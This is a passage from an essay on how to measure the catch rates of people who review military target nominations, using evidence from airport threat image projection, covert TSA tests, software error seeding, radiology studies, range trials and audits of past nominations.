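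They advise monitoring the average and, when it approaches 90 percent, replacing more images, starting with those that nearly everybody catches. This restores the differences between people's scores but lowers everyone's score. Testers in target review who do this should record which version of the library each score comes from. Otherwise a cell that scores 92 percent in spring and 84 percent in autumn will seem to have got worse when only the tests have changed.

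An earlier comparison shows how much the test items matter. In 2005 Hofer and Schwaninger correlated officers' catch rates on odd and even days:

| | Cabin baggage | Hold baggage |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 333 | 74 |
| Correlation, one month of data | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Correlation, all the data | 0.33 (7 months) | 0.94 (16 months) |

They also correlated results from successive periods. The cabin correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, while the hold correlations were 0.60 between one month and the next and 0.75 between one eight-month period and the next. They concluded that the cabin data were too unreliable for judging individuals.

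Buser and colleagues point out that this study did not count how many tests each officer had taken and did not correct for splitting the data. Correcting with the Spearman–Brown formula raises the reliability of the cabin scores only from 0.33 to 0.50, and that of the hold officers' single month from 0.70 to 0.82.

Hofer and Schwaninger offered two explanations for the gap. First, the cabin officers had practised on the same library for several weeks before the study and most were probably near their maximum, whereas the hold library was harder. Second, the hold system's combined images kept the difficulty of each test fixed, while in the cabin system it depended on the bag. The groups differed in both ways, so the study can't show which mattered more. For target review, both are reasons to prefer complete nominations that testers assemble in advance and check for difficulty.

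### Two reviewers who both catch 85

A high and reliable catch rate can still come from a reviewer who rejects almost everything. Take two reviewers, A and B, who each see 100 wrong and 100 sound test nominations:

| | Wrong nominations rejected | Sound nominations rejected | 95% interval for the false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 5 | 2–11% |
| B | 85 | 30 | 22–40% |

A and B have the same catch rate, but B has a much lower threshold for rejecting a case. On a day with 40 real nominations, 38 of them sound, A would reject about two of the sound ones and B about eleven.

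B is also worse at the job than A. If B rejected only 5 percent of sound nominations, as A does, B's catch rate would fall to about 68 percent. This assumes that z(catch rate) changes half as fast as z(false alarm rate), as it did for airport officers in the study described earlier. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, cites several studies that put this ratio at 0.6, which would lower B's catch rate to 64 percent.

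*Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, by Hofer and Schwaninger, describes how airport security officers changed their criterion after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The next day, many began to treat bags as dangerous at the slightest doubt. Catch rates rose, but so did false alarms, and the officers' ability to recognise threats stayed more or less the same. In Hofer and Schwaninger's own tests of 62 people, the catch rate and d′ correlated at between 0.74 and 0.78, so the catch rate is a rough guide to skill but ranks some people too high or too low.

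A change in the criterion can also be mistaken for fatigue. Buser tested officers who inspected images for up to an hour, in a laboratory and in a four-month trial at an airport. In the airport trial, catch rates fell with time only when officers had to inspect many images per minute. She concluded that long sessions made officers less inclined to stop a bag, rather than less able to see a threat. A commander who saw only the falling catch rate might order shorter shifts when reminding reviewers to reject doubtful cases could have helped more.

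The airport data on reliability don't help with any of this, because cabin systems don't record a true false alarm rate. Target review can measure that rate if half the test items are sound, as proposed earlier. Large differences between reviewers show up with few tests. The intervals for A and B in the table don't overlap, although each reviewer saw only 100 sound items.

### Estimating how many real errors got through

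A commander probably cares less about test scores than about how many wrong nominations reviewers have already approved. Nobody can count those directly, but software engineers have a way to estimate them. In 1970 the programmer Gerald Weinberg suggested planting bugs in programs to motivate and train the people who test them. He took the idea from radar stations, where operators watched for artificial aircraft among the real ones. Harlan Mills of IBM soon adapted it to estimate how many bugs remain.

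*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits Mills and compares his method to the way biologists count fish. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back. If a fifth of the tagged fish turn up in a second catch, that catch probably contains about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. Planted errors play the part of the tagged fish:

real errors in total = real errors caught ÷ catch rate on planted errors

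Suppose the reviewer who caught 85 of 100 tests also rejected 40 real nominations over the same months, and investigators later confirmed that those 40 were wrong. At a catch rate of 85 percent, there were about 47 wrong nominations in total, and about 7 got through.

Now suppose the reviewer recognised 25 of the 100 test items as tests and rejected them for that reason. The reviewer caught 60 of the other 75, so the true catch rate is 80 percent. Then about 50 real errors existed (40 ÷ 0.80) and 10 got through. If real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, and the reviewer catches only 60 percent of them, about 67 existed (40 ÷ 0.60) and 27 got through. The estimate of missed errors has nearly quadrupled, although the reviewer caught the same 40 real errors in every case.

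Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if 80 percent is a fair estimate, the number that got through could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20. The uncertainty is much greater when few errors are planted. In an example from the Air Force report, a program contains 100 bugs, 20 of them marked, and a tester finds 25. If five of those are marked, the estimate is 100, which is correct. If six are marked, the estimate is 83, and if four are, it is 125. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) later showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method, and testers should report those limits instead of a single figure.

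The count of 40 caught errors also has to be right. Reviewers reject sound nominations too, so someone has to investigate every rejection and decide whether the target was wrong. If 10 of the 40 were sound, reviewers caught only 30 errors, and an 80 percent catch rate implies that about 37 existed and 7 or 8 got through. Where the truth stays unclear, as it often does with judgements about who a person is, there is no reliable count to use in the calculation.

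The Air Force report also describes a version that needs no planted errors. Two people check the same program independently, and the overlap between their lists takes the place of the tags. In target review, two reviewers could work through the same queue of real nominations. If one finds 40 errors, the other finds 35 and they have 28 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 35 ÷ 28, or 50. Together they found 47, so they both missed about 3.

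This method has the strong advantage of putting no false targets into the system, but it doubles the workload and its estimate can be wrong. If some errors are hard for everyone to spot, the two lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. If one reviewer studies the pictures and the other checks the files, the lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high. In search experiments, partners tended to miss the same targets, which suggests that the estimate will more often be too low.

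### When real errors are harder than planted ones

The drop from 80 to 60 percent was invented, but software researchers have measured a far larger one. For *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until it crashes, for more than 80 years of computing time. In 16 of their test programs, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted bugs, or 85 percent. The same collection also contained 50 real bugs that people had already reported publicly, and the fuzzers found none of them.

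Mills's formula would have divided zero by 0.85 and estimated that there were no real bugs. Bundt and colleagues suggest that the planted bugs were close to the code that ordinary inputs reach, while the real ones were further away. The equivalent in target review would be a library of test cases in which the clue is always in the photograph, while real errors are in a database record that few reviewers open.

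That result is about software, and people may generalise better from planted errors to real ones. It still shows that planted errors can greatly overstate performance, so testers should estimate the number of misses using a pessimistic catch rate as well as the measured one. With 40 confirmed catches, a catch rate of 80 percent implies 10 misses, while a rate of 40 percent implies 60.

Estimating misses separately for each kind of error also helps. The reviewer described earlier caught 13 of 14 mislabelled objects, all 14 decoys and altered images, and 5 of 14 outdated records, which is 32 of 42, or 76 percent overall. Suppose the 40 confirmed real errors were 25 mislabelled objects, 5 decoys and 10 outdated records. At the overall rate, the reviewer would have missed 12 or 13 more. Dividing each count by the catch rate for that kind gives totals of about 27 mislabelled objects, 5 decoys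 and 28 outdated records, so the reviewer would have missed about 20 errors, 18 of them outdated records.

Fourteen tests of one kind of error give only a very rough estimate of its catch rate. With 5 catches in 14 tests, the confidence interval for that rate is 16 to 61 percent, so the number of outdated records that got through could be anywhere from 6 to about 50. Testers who suspect that reviewers often miss one kind of error should plant more errors of that kind.

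More tests don't help with a type of error that nobody catches, because the formula then divides by a catch rate of zero. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. He proposed the same correction for each type of error, so that a type the systems catch 10 percent of the time would count tenfold. He then rejected it for the time being, because seven of the errors got past every system. All seven were omissions, in which he had deleted something a careful reader would expect to find. An outdated record that lacks its newer photograph is also an omission.

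### Scoring a person, a cell or the whole process

Scores for individual reviewers are most useful for training. Four weeks of tests can't establish a reviewer's catch rate, but if the reviewer missed four out of five outdated records, a trainer can start with that kind of error. For decisions about someone's job, a reasonable minimum would be 200 planted errors and 200 sound items, plus a check on whether bad shifts explain the reviewer's score.

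A cell of five reviewers can be scored as a group five times as fast as one reviewer. If each reviewer gets one planted error a day, the cell will see 100 in four weeks and 500 in 20 weeks. If they catch 425 of the 500, the interval runs from 82 to 88 percent. That is precise enough to show whether a major change, such as a new software version or a doubled queue, has affected the catch rate.

But an average can hide one reviewer's low catch rate. If four reviewers catch 90 percent of tests and the fifth catches 65 percent, the cell's average is 85 percent. Managers should therefore also watch individual scores, and follow up when a reviewer's interval lies entirely below the cell's average. In this example, 65 catches in 100 tests gives an interval of 55 to 74 percent, so the fifth reviewer would stand out within five months.

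Neither score shows how many errors reach a weapon, because other people also have to approve a target. Testers can't estimate that number by multiplying the miss rates of successive approvers, since reviewers who read the same file rarely err independently. Each of the 11 AI systems in Litvak's main comparison missed between 29 and 70 of the 100 planted errors. If their misses had been unrelated, fewer than one error in a thousand should have escaped all 11 systems, but 7 of the 100 did.

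The whole process therefore needs to be measured separately, in a trial with the weapons software disconnected. If 3 of 100 wrong nominations get through, the true share is probably between 1 and 8 percent. Narrowing that range takes several hundred nominations and the time of senior officers, so few organisations will do it often. A realistic schedule would be once a year and after any change to who approves what. The participants will know that nothing they approve can be struck, which may make them more careless than usual or, with their superiors watching, more careful.

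## Checking the score against covert tests

An officer who has memorised an airport's stored threat images will score well month after month. The score is reliable but a poor guide to whether the officer would notice a real bomb. Reliability calculations compare test items only with each other, so scores can be consistently too high if all the items share a fault, such as bags that are too simple.

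Validity is how well the score predicts performance on real cases. Airports can't measure it directly because real bombs are rare. The closest substitute is a covert test, where a knife or mock bomb is physically in the bag, so the X-ray has no image-merging flaws that could give it away.

### Smuggling attempts at one airport

Buser and colleagues had covert test results from the same European airport that supplied their TIP records. The airport recruited people to smuggle guns, knives, mock bombs and other prohibited items through security. Its quality control team chose the items and hiding places and graded the difficulty of each attempt. After each test, the team discussed the result with the officers and graded the difficulty again from the recorded X-ray image.

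The analysis left out tests with items hidden on the body, which an X-ray officer never sees. For each remaining test, the researchers averaged the officer's TIP results from the six months before and after it. Each officer had about 1,070 TIP images but only two or three covert tests.

Officers caught 79 percent of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for TIP images. The odds of catching an item, meaning the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it, were 1.46 times as high for each additional standard deviation of TIP score (95 percent interval about 1.25 to 1.72). An officer who would otherwise catch 79 percent of items would catch about 85 percent with a TIP score one standard deviation higher, and about 72 percent with a score one standard deviation lower.

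Some of the article's figures are inconsistent. The factor of 1.46 comes from the results table, while the text gives 1.48. The analysis covers 1,184 tests of 468 officers, but other passages mention 1,194 tests or 474 officers. These discrepancies are too small to matter. However, the counts by type of item add up to 1,483 rather than 1,184, which is harder to explain, so the differences between guns, knives and bombs are less trustworthy than the overall result.

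The difficulty of the test mattered much more than the officer's TIP score. Applying the coefficients in the results table to a smuggled gun, with the checkpoint and X-ray machine that the model uses as its baseline, gives these catch rates:

| Difficulty of the covert test | TIP score one standard deviation below average | Average TIP score | One standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 76% | 82% | 87% |
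| Middle | 51% | 61% | 69% |
| Highest | 27% | 35% | 44% |

The effect of difficulty may be somewhat inflated, because the team regraded each test after learning the result and may have judged missed items to be harder. Even so, the average of 79 percent depends heavily on how many hard tests the airport chose to run, so, like the TIP score, it isn't the "real" catch rate.

Buser and colleagues conclude that TIP scores can separate stronger officers from weaker ones and show change over time, but that nobody should expect an officer with a score of 90 percent to catch 90 percent of actual threats. Their data support comparing officers better than tracking change. TIP scores rose over the four years, but the model has no term for time, so it can't show whether covert test results rose too.

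### Two American data sets

Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018), in *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, mainly studied a different test, in which US officers searched 72 simulated bag images on a tablet. They found that officers who did well on it were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint. They also compared TIP scores with covert test results. According to Buser and colleagues, the two correlated at 0.31 in one data set and not at all in another, and Mitroff and colleagues concluded that the validity of TIP remained unclear.

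When Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2017) presented the work as a poster, Mitroff and Sharpe declared that they co-owned a company that assesses aviation security performance. Such a company could gain from doubts about TIP, but the weak results also have a more ordinary explanation.

Each officer takes so few covert tests that the resulting score is mostly chance. With two or three tests each, chance adds a standard deviation of about 26 points to officers' scores. If their true catch rates in covert tests have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, roughly the effect of TIP score in the European data, even a TIP score that ranked the officers perfectly would correlate at only about 0.24 with their covert results. If the American officers also took only a few covert tests each, a correlation of 0.31 is about as high as anyone could expect, and it is unsurprising that a second data set showed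 no correlation.

The European study therefore deserves more weight, although it covers only one airport. To validate injected tests for target review, an organisation would need hundreds of covert tests spread over many reviewers, which a cell of five can't provide alone.

### Undercover tests at American checkpoints

The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, which is independent of TSA, also sends people through checkpoints with hidden items. *TSA* (Roth, 2015), the inspector general's testimony to Congress, describes multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes. The testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. The results were consistent across the airports, and Roth called them "disappointing and troubling".

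The exact results of the covert tests are classified. The widely reported failure rate of 95 percent, which 50SkyShades repeated, is not an official figure. Neffenger, TSA's head at the time, told senators that the failure rate had "greatly disturbed" him, so it must have been high.

The number of tests is public for some older results. Police Magazine (2007) reported that officers caught bomb materials in 25 percent of 70 tests in Los Angeles and 40 percent of 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare. From chance alone, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 36 percent in Los Angeles and 30 to 51 percent in Chicago.

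Roth said the 2015 tests covered the whole checkpoint and exposed failures of technology, procedure and people, with some layers of security "simply missing". TIP doesn't measure whether a body scanner fails to show an object or a hand search misses what the X-ray officer saw. In a set of 12 tests at Minneapolis, summarised by Defense Daily, officers reportedly failed nine and passed two. The other was inconclusive because a badly calibrated scanner had not detected simulated explosives, which could happen even if the officer at the X-ray screen had a perfect TIP score.

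An official reply quoted in Techdirt's *TSA* objected that the tests examined only "a discrete segment" of the agency's defences. That is a fair point about whether an attack would succeed, since an attacker also has to get past intelligence work and locked cockpit doors, but it doesn't excuse the checkpoint's failures in the tests.

Roth (2016) explains in *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA* that the 2015 round tested the officers together with the body scanners' automated target recognition, the software that marks suspicious places on a passenger. There is a close parallel in target review, where a reviewer who handles nominations perfectly can't make up for a system that supplies an old map.

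DHS OIG (2017), the same watchdog, again found weaknesses in officers' performance, equipment and procedures. The latest known tests led to a final report on 1 November 2025. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that investigators asked whether the scanners were adequate for a new policy of letting passengers keep their shoes on. According to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, the press had reported that some scanners could not scan shoes at all. Threat image projection would not have revealed that problem.

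The department then limited access to a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, and by March 2026 the inspector general had still not received TSA's formal response. The agency's acting head had testified that she had read the final report and agreed with it, according to Duckworth. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), aviation security professor Jeffrey Price cautions against judging today's screening only by old findings and wants more recent tests. Recent tests exist, but outsiders can't see the results. A military that runs covert tests of target review would also classify the results, so it should decide before the first test which engineers and commanders will receive them.

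### Keeping a covert test covert

Covert tests can also give scores that are too high. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that a contractor repeated the tests that TSA staff ran at their local airports, and officers did worse on the contractor's tests. TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably overstated performance, partly because local staff had struggled to keep their tests secret. In another case, according to Defense Daily, TSA officials alerted airport staff to an inspector general's undercover test and described one of the testers.

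TSA then sent teams from headquarters to repeat a sample of the local tests and compared the results. GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. The headquarters and local results agreed well enough for checked baggage but not for checkpoints, so secrecy, or some other difference in how the local teams ran their tests, was still a problem.

Several of TSA's rules would suit a targeting cell:

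- Testers come from outside the unit and don't return to the same place within a set period.
- The local commander learns of a test only just before it starts.
- Testers run the same test in several places at once and then leave, because word spreads quickly.
- Analysts decide in advance which results to exclude, such as those from someone who has already seen the item.
- After a failure, testers record the step at which it happened and the cause.

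The rule about telling the commander needs to change because a false target is more dangerous than a mock bomb. The duty officer who keeps the test log should always know about a test in advance.

Covert cases can also be useful for training. *Simulating for real* (Walter, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) proposes covert "security drills" that officers meet during normal work and then discuss without fear of punishment. Reviewers may be more willing to explain why they approved a wrong nomination if they can't lose their jobs over the answer.

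### Test sessions and normal work

Target reviewers in an exercise know that it is an exercise. The best evidence of how much that matters comes from radiology, and it is mixed. In the hospital study described earlier, radiologists missed far fewer of the same cancers in a test session than in the clinic.

David Gur and colleagues found the opposite overall in 2008. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had originally judged in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, they had performed better in the clinic when both missed cancers and needless recalls were counted. The test session also exaggerated the differences between radiologists.

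Later findings have been more favorable to test sessions. In 2013 an Australian group led by Soh compared radiologists' test results with their breast screening records and concluded that test sets can reflect clinical performance reasonably well.

The disagreement probably arises because a test session changes several things at once. Cancers become more common, which reduces misses. No patient depends on the answer, which may make readers less careful or more willing to ask for another look. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction to exercise scores, such as subtracting ten points, and have to compare exercises with normal work in their own organisation, using the same reviewers and similar cases.

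### Decoys and civilian trucks on a range

In target review, the closest equivalent to a bag containing a mock bomb is a military range with objects parked on it. Testers could put out real missile launchers, inflatable decoys, trucks with air compressors and school buses, then fly the usual sensors over them. The operational software would nominate the objects it identified as targets, and the usual reviewers would approve or reject each nomination with the weapons software disconnected.

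Suppose 40 of the objects are decoys or civilian vehicles. The software nominates 25 of them, analysts reject 19 of those 25, and the officer who approves strikes rejects two more. Four of the 40, or 10 percent, are approved for a strike. The analysts' catch rate is 76 percent.

An injected-test programme could measure only the second figure. The range also shows that the software left 15 of the objects alone and that the officer stopped only a third of the errors that reached the officer. The counts are small, though, so the true share getting through could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 percent, and the analysts' true catch rate from 57 to 89 percent.

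A range can also show whether injected tests are too easy. If reviewers reject 85 percent of mislabelled trucks in injected tests but 70 percent on the range, in similar terrain, testers should use the lower figure to estimate how many real errors got through. If reviewers caught 40 real errors, as in the earlier example, the estimate of missed errors would rise from 7 to 17. Testers would need about 120 injected cases and 120 range cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points, or 24 of each per reviewer in a cell of five.

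Range tests are poor at measuring whether reviewers catch two of the most serious kinds of error. A truck newly parked on a range has no history, so there is no outdated record to check unless testers invent one. Range tests, like injected tests, are little use for testing judgements about who a person is. Wrong objects are also likely to be far more common on a range than in war, which makes them easier to catch, so testers should surround them with a lot of ordinary traffic.

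Location is another problem, because reviewers who normally watch a foreign country will notice coordinates on home soil. Testers could disguise the coordinates, but the case then becomes an assembled test item and needs all the barriers described earlier.

### Red teams that change the inputs

A red team, a group that plays the enemy, could test target review on a copy of the databases and sensor feeds that is cut off from live operations. The team might restore an old record that lists a school as a barracks, swap the labels on two vehicles, or alter the translation of an intercept so that it contradicts the photographs.

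This can test for errors that a range can't. Investigators could follow one false record through the whole process and see whether the software flagged it, whether the analyst opened the newer photograph, and whether the military lawyer asked how old the record was. They could also see whether reviewers can trace a suspicious record to its source and get it corrected.

A covert test can't show how often such errors happen, because the red team decides what to plant. A skilled team with full access to the databases could probably fool nearly everyone, while a careless one would make the reviewers look good. Techdirt makes this criticism of the 2015 airport tests, arguing that officers who do better against untrained auditors haven't necessarily improved. A red team's report should state how much access the team had and how long it worked, and later teams should get the same access and time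 if anyone wants to compare the results.

Red teams can also test the wrong things. GAO found that TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 ways to attack through the lanes for pre-approved travellers, but only one of the 30 scenarios that one TSA office tested the next year involved those lanes. The office had relied mostly on its staff's judgement to choose the scenarios. A military could reduce this risk by drawing part of each red team's list of tests at random from the military's own confirmed errors.

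### Auditing past nominations

In the most direct check, investigators take actual nominations that reviewers have already decided on, find out what each target was, and count the mistakes. The reviewers were working under real pressure and didn't know anyone would check the case, so the count doesn't need adjusting for people behaving differently when they know they're being tested.

Verified answers are scarce. The attacker usually can't visit the site, and the strike may have destroyed the evidence. Vehicles move, and people on both sides have reasons to misreport what was there. Investigators may never learn whether a man was a fighter. Even for the school in Minab, published death tolls differed. Rejected nominations are even harder to verify, because usually nobody goes back to look.

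The cases with a known answer are also a biased sample. Suppose reviewers approved 1,000 nominations, 50 of them wrong. Relatives and journalists draw attention to wrong strikes, so suppose the truth emerges for 60 percent of the wrong approvals but only 10 percent of the sound ones. An audit of the known cases would find 30 wrong out of 125, or 24 percent, when the true share is 5 percent. If the truth usually came from the military's own reports, and these rarely admitted mistakes, the audit would instead understate the share of wrong approvals.

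Investigators can avoid the bias by choosing the sample before they know the answers. They could draw 100 approved nominations at random each quarter and try equally hard to verify each one, using later imagery, captured documents, witnesses and visits to accessible sites. They should also sample rejected nominations to estimate how many sound targets the reviewers turned down.

Some cases will stay unresolved, and the audit should report them instead of dropping them. If 60 of the 100 approved targets prove sound, 4 prove wrong and 36 remain unknown, then between 4 and 40 percent of the sample was wrong. A range that wide is of little use for scoring a reviewer, but it gives the commander an upper limit on the error rate in the sample. Each unresolved case that investigators settle narrows the range by one percentage point.
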